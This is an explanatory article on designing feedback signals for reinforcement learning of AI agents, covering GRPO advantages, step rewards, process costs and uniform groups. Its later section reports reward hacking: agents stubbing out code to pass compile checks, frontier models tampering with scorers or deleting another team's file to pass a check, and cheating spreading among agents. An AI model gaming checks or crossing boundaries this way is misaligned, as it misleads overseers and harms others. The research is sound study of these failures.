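# Granularity and process costs in feedback signals for training AI agents

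## How agents are trained from feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a checker scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models first applied it mostly to single answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They now also use it to train agents, which are language models that work on a task over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. For example, a coding agent searches a repository, edits a file, runs the tests and uses the output to decide what to do next.

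The score in such training is often a single bit. A program checks the finished work, for instance by running a test suite, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. That bit doesn't show which action caused a failure, or whether a successful agent went straight to the answer or got there through repeated errors and retries. Researchers have therefore tried richer signals, including scores for intermediate steps, methods for locating the faulty action, written feedback and penalties for tool calls. All of these take resources to obtain, and an agent can learn to score better on many of them without doing better work. Judging them requires some understanding of how a training update uses a score.

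### The agent loop

At each turn, the model receives the history: the task, its own earlier actions and the environment's replies. It writes a message, usually containing a tool call. The environment runs the call and returns the output, which is added to the history. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or a rollout in many papers. The outcome reward is the single score given at the end.

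A single bit of feedback at the end of a trajectory has to cover every turn in it, and trajectories can be long. Zhang (2026) puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for distributing credit. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software, and one of their models averaged 83.7 turns per attempt.

### From a score to an update

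A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and samples from those probabilities. Training changes the model's parameters, written θ, so that the expected reward rises. The standard tool is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model seen as a rule for choosing actions:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

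Here *J* is the expected reward, and *π*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the model gives to token *a* after history *h*. The update is a sum over the tokens the model wrote. Each term is the change to the parameters that would make that token more likely after the same history, multiplied by a number *A*. All of the feedback enters the update through *A*, which is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged.

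The sum covers only tokens that the model wrote. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds, but the terms for those responses vanish from the derivative because they do not depend on θ. Trainers therefore mask out tool outputs and retrieved documents.

The simplest choice for *A* is the reward itself. That works on average but is very noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to be expected anyway. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and reduces the noise. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to predict future reward at every token, which gives each token its own advantage. That network is typically about as large as the model being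 trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group-relative policy optimisation or GRPO. It samples a group of *G* attempts at the same task and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in trajectory *i* then receives the same value *A<sub>i</sub>*. Unlike PPO, GRPO gives every step equal credit, regardless of what the step contributed (*FIPO*, 2026). The full training objective, set out in *DAPO* (2025), also uses clipping to remove the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update, but this does not make the credit more specific. Zhang points out that in an agent's trajectory, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it.

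*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that dividing by the standard deviation biases training by giving different tasks different weights, and proposed dropping this step. In a group of eight attempts with seven successes and one failure, subtracting the mean gives each success +0.125 and the failure −0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.33, changes these to +0.38 and −2.65, whereas an evenly split group gets +1 and −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, concludes that the formula puts most emphasis on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

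Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with binary rewards, a group's update is the average direction of its successes minus that of its failures, scaled by a multiplier. The multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the method divides advantages by that standard deviation, and the standard deviation squared if it does not. For the same contrast between successes and failures, an even split therefore outweighs a 7–1 split by a factor of 1.5 with the division and 2.3 without it. Dividing weakens the preference for tasks with more evenly split outcomes but does not reverse it.

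Some current recipes only subtract the mean. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* for Xiaomi's code agents, with 16 attempts per task, and *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) does it for models that solve operations-research problems. The worked example below also only subtracts the mean, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

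### Three properties of a signal

Feedback signals differ in their granularity, the information they carry and whether they include process costs. Discussions often conflate these three properties, although a designer can change any one without changing the others.

Granularity is the size of the unit that a signal scores separately. An outcome reward scores the whole trajectory, while finer signals score a turn, a segment of text or a single token. GRPO can use either an outcome reward or a finer signal. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the token's own step onwards.

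Information is what the signal conveys about the unit it scores. It may be one bit, such as pass or fail, a number, such as the share of tests that pass, or text, such as an error message that names the failing function. Text can convey far more than a number, but the update formula can't use it directly, so developers have to convert it into an advantage or show it to the model in some other way.

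Process cost is the tool calls, failed calls, retries, tokens and time that an attempt uses to reach its result. Most outcome rewards ignore it. Dong and colleagues note that under binary rewards, all passing trajectories in a group receive the same advantage, so training cannot favor the efficient ones.

Step rewards and process costs are easily confused, partly because papers often call a step reward a "process reward". A step reward is a score for an intermediate step, usually for whether the step was correct or useful. A grader that marks every turn right or wrong supplies step rewards, but its scores may not depend on whether the agent needed 5 turns or 50. A single final score equal to success minus a small penalty per call includes process costs but no step rewards. A designer can also combine the two, for instance by attaching a penalty to the turn in which a call failed. Shen and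 colleagues also separate them in their classification, where reward density concerns how many positions receive a signal and terms that discourage length come under reward shaping.

### Four attempts at one task

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the same coding task. Attempt A succeeds in 5 calls. B succeeds in 12 calls, including 4 failed retries. C does nearly everything right but fails at its last step, after 8 calls. D goes wrong immediately and fails after 3 calls.

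With a binary reward, attempts A, B, C and D score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +0.5, and C and D each get −0.5. Subtracting 0.02 for each call changes the scores to 0.90, 0.76, −0.16 and −0.06, with a mean of 0.36. Then adding 0.25 times a progress score, which estimates how much of the task the attempt completed, raises the mean to 0.535 if the progress scores are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.

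| Attempt | Result | Calls | Advantage, binary reward | With 0.02 charged per call | With the charge and progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | 5 | +0.50 | +0.54 | +0.615 |
| B | succeeds after four failed retries | 12 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.475 |
| C | fails at the last step | 8 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.495 |
| D | fails at once | 3 | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.595 |

The penalty per call correctly ranks A above B among the successes, but it also ranks C, the near miss, below D, which achieved nothing. Because the binary reward left C and D tied, any penalty per call, however small, would have done this. The progress term corrects the problem by ranking C above D, but if its weight were below 0.125, the penalty for C's five extra calls would still exceed the reward for its progress.

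Near misses like C do occur. Hou and colleagues describe an agent repairing a division-by-zero error in the Python library Dask. Its patch passed 471 existing regression tests and one of the two tests written for the issue but failed the other, so the agent's reward was 0.

In all three columns, every turn in a trajectory still gets the same advantage. B's four failed retries each get +0.40, so the update makes them more likely, though less strongly than before. The charge also doesn't distinguish these retries from B's three other extra calls, which may have been sensible checks. Discouraging the retries without affecting the rest of B would require a signal that acts on individual turns.

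The binary reward likewise gives all eight of C's calls −0.5, including the seven good ones. A signal that penalizes only the last step would give the eighth call −0.5 and the first seven 0. If A and C began with the same search of the repository, the binary reward would give that search +0.5 in A and −0.5 in C, and the two would cancel. If only C's last step is penalized, the +0.5 from A remains. And if only C found the true cause of the bug, the update would no longer train the agent away from finding it.

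Trajectory-level credit favors the right actions on average. An action that helps appears more often in successes than in failures, so over enough attempts its positive advantages outweigh its negative ones. But the signal is noisy, and when trajectories are long and successes are few, this can take very many attempts. Perfectly accurate step-level advantages would give the same average update with fewer samples, but advantages that regularly penalize the wrong step would change that average.

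The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each trajectory, so length matters even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Each token in a longer trajectory gets a smaller share of the advantage. If all calls were equally long, each of A's calls would carry a weight of 0.100 and each of B's 0.042, a mild preference for short successes. Among the failures, the longer trajectory would be penalised less per call, with a weight of −0.063 for each of C's calls and −0.167 for each of D's. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this as a bias that favours long wrong answers, and removed it.

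### When every attempt scores the same

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a uniform group produces no update, apart from any separate term that holds the model close to its starting point. (The version with the standard deviation gives zero divided by zero, which implementations treat as zero.)

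How often this happens follows from the success rate. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the *G* attempts be independent. All of them succeed with probability *p*<sup>*G*</sup>, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>. The two events exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{uniform group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard task with *p* = 0.05 and a group of eight, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%, and the probability that every attempt succeeds is negligible. About two-thirds of groups therefore provide no training signal. At *p* = 0.5 the figure is below 1%, and *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are informative anywhere between *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the agent solves 95% of the time also yields uniform groups 66% of the time. The agent has little left to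 learn about succeeding at such a task, but a binary reward also hides differences in quality between its successful attempts.

Doubling the number of attempts in a group only halves the success rate below which most groups are uniform. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, compute this threshold for three group sizes: 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. They also observed a coding model drop below the threshold for groups of eight. Its success rate on test problems was 18.7% before reinforcement learning and 2.0% at step 200, and it never regained its early peak. At a 2.0% success rate, 85% of groups of eight are uniform.

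The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to a success rate averaged over tasks understates the share of uniform groups. One of Hou and colleagues' starting models succeeded on 99.4% of 342 easy software tasks, 0.5% of 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of 1,771 hard ones. Its average success rate was about 11%, for which the formula gives 40% uniform groups at *G* = 8. Applying the formula to each set separately gives about 97%. This rough estimate from the published rates suggests that nearly all early attempts in such a run yield no update.

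Estimates and measurements for mathematics are lower but still large. Bay and Yearick estimate the share at 44% for groups of eight, using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a training run on the MATH dataset, also with groups of eight, and found uniform groups in 58.77% of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run.

Uniform groups waste a lot of computation in agent training. Eight attempts of 83.7 turns each take about 670 turns of model calls and tool execution, and the trainer learns that the group is uniform only after running them all. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, criticizes fixed-size groups for this and samples only until it can assemble a group with an acceptable mix of successes and failures. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* compared several remedies. Shifting attempts away from easy problems gave the best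 final accuracy, 48.87%. An artificial reward for uniform groups sped up early learning but then increased response length to 2.3 times the baseline.

Finer granularity alone does not help when every attempt in a group fails. Some methods match steps from different attempts that share the same state and compare the discounted final rewards that followed. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) observes that when every final reward is zero, these step-level values are all zero too. They therefore add no information. Judging the steps separately does add information, and in *TRCA* (2026) such judgements become the main source of contrast whenever all attempts have the same outcome.

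A process cost also breaks the tie, but not necessarily in a useful direction. If C and D were the whole group, a penalty of 0.02 per call would give C an advantage of −0.05 and D an advantage of +0.05, and the update would train the agent to give up early.

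## What agents learn from final success alone

A reward based only on final success carries no information about how the agent succeeded, and it produces no update when every attempt at a task ends the same way. Many developers still train agents with it, for good reasons.

Once a task has a test suite or a known answer, computing the reward for another attempt takes only one more run of the check. It doesn't require people to label steps or a second model to read the trajectory.

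A pass-or-fail reward also has an advantage when the check is sound, meaning that work passes if and only if it does the job. An agent can then raise its average reward only by doing the job more often. Mixed rewards lose that property. They also have weights that the designer can set wrongly, which a pass-or-fail reward does not. In the four-attempt example, the penalty per call ranked the near miss below the attempt that failed at once, unless the designer gave progress enough weight.

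Rewarding only final success also leaves the agent free to find its own method. To score steps, a designer has to decide what good work looks like before seeing the agent's best work. A scorer that treats rereading a file as waste will penalise an agent that has learned to reread before editing, even if that habit makes the agent succeed more often.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach influential in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a model, R1-Zero, with GRPO, using simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer and the required output format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and started over. The paper gives three reasons for not using step rewards: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, they are hard to judge reliably at scale, and the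 model can exploit a learned step scorer, which also takes extra compute to retrain. The last two reasons also apply to agents, but defining a step is less of a problem because tool calls already divide an agent's trajectory into turns.

### What improves during training

R1-Zero wrote single answers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined what changes when agents learn over many turns. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO and 16 attempts per task. There were five environments:

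- FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole
- DeepCoder-MT, programming problems in which the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises
- BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling
- InterCode-SQL, in which the agent queries a database
- Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks

The main measure, Pass@(*K*,*T*), is the probability that at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most *T* turns. With the full number of turns, the trained models stayed ahead of the originals as *K* rose to 128. Earlier work on single answers had found, by contrast, that the original model catches up if it gets enough tries, which suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent.

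The results were different with fewer turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the turns and with all of them. BudgetMix is a training variant described below.

| Environment (full turn limit) | Original, quarter | GRPO, quarter | BudgetMix, quarter | Original, full | GRPO, full | BudgetMix, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
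| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary GRPO training improved every score at the full turn limit but none when agents had only a quarter as many turns. For Qwen3-8B on DeepCoder-MT, it lowered the quarter-limit score from 42.8% to 31.5%. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but that can't explain the results on DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, where a single good submission is enough.

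To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations, sampled 16 next actions from each and compared their average quality. They measured quality by the exact value of each move in FrozenLake and by the share of unit tests each program passed in DeepCoder-MT. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

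The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. The researchers created error states by making a bad move in FrozenLake or having a small model damage the program in DeepCoder-MT. From these states, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. It also finished the task more often than the original model, with success rates of 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT. These artificial errors are only proxies for the ones agents make themselves, but the researchers also used 191 BFCL trajectories that already contained a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected the call at the next turn in 41.4% of these cases, against 27.2% for the original.

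A comparison of probabilities on Terminal-Bench suggests that training mostly taught the model to string together actions it could already take. The original model gave the trained model's individual actions probabilities that overlapped heavily with those it gave its own, but the small differences added up over a whole successful trajectory. The logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original's reached about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories, against 26 for the original's. A positive value was expected for the trained model's trajectories, because a model's own samples are on average more probable under that model than under another, so the evidence is the size of the value.

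So success-only training made these agents better at recovering from errors without making them more careful. This is roughly what the reward encourages, since an agent that finishes in time gets a 1 whether it recovered from errors or never made any. The agents may also have scored poorly with a quarter of the turns because ordinary training always allowed the full number.

Better step signals helped in one environment, FrozenLake. Rewarding each move by its exact value kept performance steady under tight limits, and so did GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state in different attempts. On BFCL, where exact step values can't be calculated, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO under tight limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong language model, did not consistently judge steps well.

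BudgetMix varies the turn limit during training without changing the reward. For each group of attempts, it draws a limit between 10% and 100% of the full one, tells the agent the limit, and gives a reward of 0 to any attempt that runs out of turns. It improved on ordinary training by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full limit and 1.3 points at the full limit, across both models, four environments and three training algorithms. The decline in step quality on DeepCoder-MT also disappeared.

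The reward is still binary and still covers the whole trajectory, but the limit adds a process cost. With a limit of ten calls, attempt B in the earlier example, which needed 12, would score 0, while A would still score 1. The method is blunt because it would penalize B's useful calls along with its failed retries. Even so, part of the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found came from the training conditions rather than the coarseness of the signal.

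### When a verdict teaches step checking

An outcome reward can improve intermediate work if the final result depends closely enough on that work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) showed this for a verifier, a model that judges other models' work. The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. But GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, including the reasoning and the labels, so training reinforces careful checking if it leads to correct verdicts more often.

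The paper supports this with an argument from information theory. Let *D* be the true verdict, *Y* the true step labels, *R* the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason, and *Z* the reasoning it writes. Entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and mutual information, *I*, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another.

Before the model reasons, the uncertainty about the verdict is *H*(*D* | *R*). The model bases its verdict on *R* and *Z* alone. If it is wrong with probability *P<sub>e</sub>*, a standard result called Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that remains after the reasoning to *H<sub>b</sub>*(*P<sub>e</sub>*), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The reasoning must have supplied the difference. Some of that information may concern the verdict without concerning the steps, but no more than *H*(*D*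 | *Y*, *R*), the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if all the step labels were known. Subtracting this as well gives

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

Suppose that right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike at first sight, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A verifier that errs 10% of the time has *H<sub>b</sub>* = 0.47. If the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If they leave 0.5 bits, that minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

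The formula also implies that the effect should weaken in three cases. If the model can guess the verdict from surface features, *H*(*D* | *R*) is small and the reasoning can add little information. If training fails to reduce wrong verdicts, *H<sub>b</sub>*(*P<sub>e</sub>*) stays large. If success depends only loosely on the correctness of individual steps, *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*) is large. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to write faithful step-by-step reasoning at all, a limitation the formula does not cover.

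A verifier could satisfy the bound without ever finding the faulty step in a solution. In mathematics, knowing only that a solution is wrong already gives some information about its steps, since at least one of them must be invalid. Experiments are needed to test whether training makes a verifier better at finding the faulty step.

Models can learn to locate errors in a solution from training that labels the whole solution only as right or wrong. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled this way raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first error in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gained 13.9 points, but only 0.7 when the researchers had it output labels without written reasoning. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have found a shortcut, because it quickly got better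 at judging whether solutions were correct while its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined.

The effect was smaller for agent trajectories. Average accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, and the best model reached only 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the looser link between steps and success, since an agent may fail by never looking something up, which leaves no single step clearly invalid.

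A year earlier, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had reported that outcome rewards eroded reasoning. The study trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters on three small games, and a 3-billion-parameter version on a simulated web shop. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the written reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Some trajectories earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there. Agents trained with reasoning solved 21.5% of Sokoban puzzles, about the same as the 20.7% solved by agents trained without it. On a version with unfamiliar symbols, the agents trained without reasoning did better, solving 26.2% against 18.8%.

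Wang and colleagues presume that the sparse final reward was to blame, because it can't separate coherent reasoning from successful trial and error. They did not test this by training the same agents with a finer reward. They also suggest that the games were simple enough for shallow strategies to work, which would make this a case of Fan and colleagues' shortcut condition. A game of choosing between two options supports that reading. The reasoning shrank to 17.6 tokens when the options' names hinted at the right choice, but only to 30.7 when the names were misleading and the agent had more to work out. The models were also very small by current standards, so the result is better evidence that hollow reasoning can earn full reward than that it usually will.

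### When the check is weaker than the goal

Training on final success alone assumes that the check measures what the designer wants. It did not in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), where agents repaired C and C++ programs that failed to compile, with no tests available during training. A patch that doesn't compile is certainly wrong, but one can compile even if it deletes necessary code or replaces a function with an empty stub.

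The team trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 1,110 such failures, with eight attempts at each, and evaluated it on another 400. When the agent was rewarded only for code that compiled, the compilation rate jumped early in training and then slipped back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or fell slightly. The agent was learning shortcuts that satisfied the compiler. Researchers call it reward exploitation, or reward hacking, when an agent raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

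GRPO can amplify such shortcuts on hard tasks, because a false pass gets a larger advantage when fewer honest attempts succeed. If seven honest attempts fail and one attempt passes by deleting the faulty code, the shortcut gets an advantage of +0.875 and each honest failure gets −0.125.

Li and colleagues made three corrections but kept GRPO's advantage formula. First, they redefined the outcome reward. A second model, Kimi-K2.5, compared each patch that compiled with the developers' own fix, which the team had trimmed to the necessary lines. An attempt earned 0 if it did not compile, 0.5 if it compiled but behaved differently from the trimmed fix, and 1 if it compiled and behaved the same way. The middle score also preserves some difference between scores within a group when no attempt is fully correct.

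They then redistributed credit within each trajectory that compiled. The judge gave every step a score between 0 and 1, with low scores for actions such as reopening a file the agent had already read. In a trajectory with a positive advantage, a step's weight is its score divided by the trajectory's average score. Three equally long steps scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so an advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.75, +0.5 and +0.25. When the advantage is negative, lower-scoring steps get larger penalties. This reweighting never changes how attempts rank against each other, which limits how much an agent can gain by optimizing for the judge's scores. But it can't turn a positive advantage into a negative one, so a poor step in a successful trajectory still becomes more likely unless its score is 0.

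The last fix kept the attempts in a group comparable. The team excluded trajectories from the update when a container failed to start or a compilation timed out in a crowded queue, because a reward of 0 would have penalised the agent for something it did not cause. When an agent fell into endless repetition, they kept only the final step, so that the penalty applied to the repetition and not to the work before it.

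Together the repairs raised the share of correct repairs from 38.5% to 53.5%. The separate effects are less certain:

- The middle score made little difference to accuracy. Training with it gave 48.0%, and a binary reward for fully correct repairs gave 47.5%, a difference of two tasks in 400. Under the binary reward, the compilation rate fell from 87.8% to 84.3%, and attempts became longer. Both runs continued from a model that had already trained with the middle score, so the comparison leaves open how a binary reward would have done from the start, when correct repairs were rarer.
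- The step weights raised accuracy from 48.0% to 53.0% and cut the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0. A score on 400 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance may account for part of the accuracy gain. The drop in steps also appeared during training, from 21.2 to 13.9.
- The effect of keeping attempts comparable is unknown. Li and colleagues did not measure it separately, because training often collapsed in preliminary runs when they switched off any part of it.

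The main lesson is that results depend on what the outcome reward measures. Rewarding compilation did not produce more correct repairs, but training that also rewarded agreement with a known fix raised accuracy from 38.5% to 48.0%, before any step scores were added. Outcome rewards are attractive because they take little work to produce, and this one lost much of that advantage. Every task needed a reference fix, a judge had to assess every patch that compiled, and only 1,510 of 12,618 recorded build failures remained after the team's filtering. The same judge also scores the final evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. The team checked 400 of its verdicts against human annotations.

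### What a success score hides

Finished models also get passing results in ways nobody wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model that completes a difficult task may have exploited the task or its environment instead of showing the ability under test.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose,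 and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it would have passed a check that measured only free space.

The rates vary widely. Gray Swan lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports further results from the same test, with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two agents with the same success rate could therefore differ greatly in how they achieved it.

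These figures do not show that outcome rewards caused the cheating. Gray Swan compared finished products that differ in size, data and training methods, not one model trained under two kinds of reward. Li and colleagues' compilation experiment is closer to causal evidence, because it changed the reward while keeping the starting model and the tasks the same.

Instructions can also affect whether agents cheat, even without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on leading models that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

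Developers have to detect such runs before they can withhold reward from them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that detection usually relies on human inspection or on language models as judges, and that both can be unreliable. It instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can recognise when an agent takes one. A training check could use the same method to give those runs a 0, but it would catch only the planted shortcuts.

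## Step labels against final answers in mathematics

Bad work could produce a passing result long before language models used tools. Researchers first compared step labels with final answers in school mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can judge each line of the working.

### The first two comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators read 200 solutions per model to identify wrong steps.

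One version of the model learned only from final answers. After seeing five worked examples, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, over several rounds. Another version was trained on every step by imitating full solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. Final-answer error was almost the same, at 23.5% for the answer-trained version and 22.3% for the imitation-trained version, but reasoning error was 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second. In one solution with the correct answer, the answer-trained version wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". However, it needed only one to four tokens of labels per problem, while the imitation-trained version needed hundreds.

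The team also trained two kinds of reward model, both of which score a solution after every step. The outcome-trained model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The step-trained model learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions to predict whether all the steps so far were right. The table shows the results of using these models to choose among the 96 solutions and for reinforcement learning.

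| Training of the solver | Method of choosing the answer | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | outcome-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
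| Human solutions, then RL with outcome-trained reward model | outcome-trained reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then RL with step-trained reward model | step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The reasoning-error figures are rough. The 19.8%, for instance, is the midpoint between 7.9%, which requires both annotators to flag a step, and 31.7%, which requires only one. Still, the outcome-trained reward model did surprisingly well at reducing reasoning error. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. Fan and colleagues' verifiers later showed a similar effect. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead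 to a right answer. The comparison is also biased towards finding the two reward models similar, because the step-trained model started from the outcome-trained model's parameters.

A year later, researchers at OpenAI found a much clearer advantage for step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (from the MATH dataset) and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To get more from this work, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since each had to contain at least one step that the reward model had scored wrongly.

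The step-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the outcome-trained reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome-trained model did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics, but its results on competition mathematics put it ahead overall.

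These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, controlled experiment in which the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, using one of three kinds of label: the large model's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, or an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, followed by whole-solution labels. The answer check came last; it marks a solution as correct even if the reasoning is bad. The advantage of step labels over answer checking therefore came partly from catching such solutions and partly from locating the error.

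### Selecting solutions and training on them

Lightman and colleagues trained a model to write solutions in separate steps, then kept it fixed and tested only how well a reward model picked from its solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. A reward model that picks solutions well may still be a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning.

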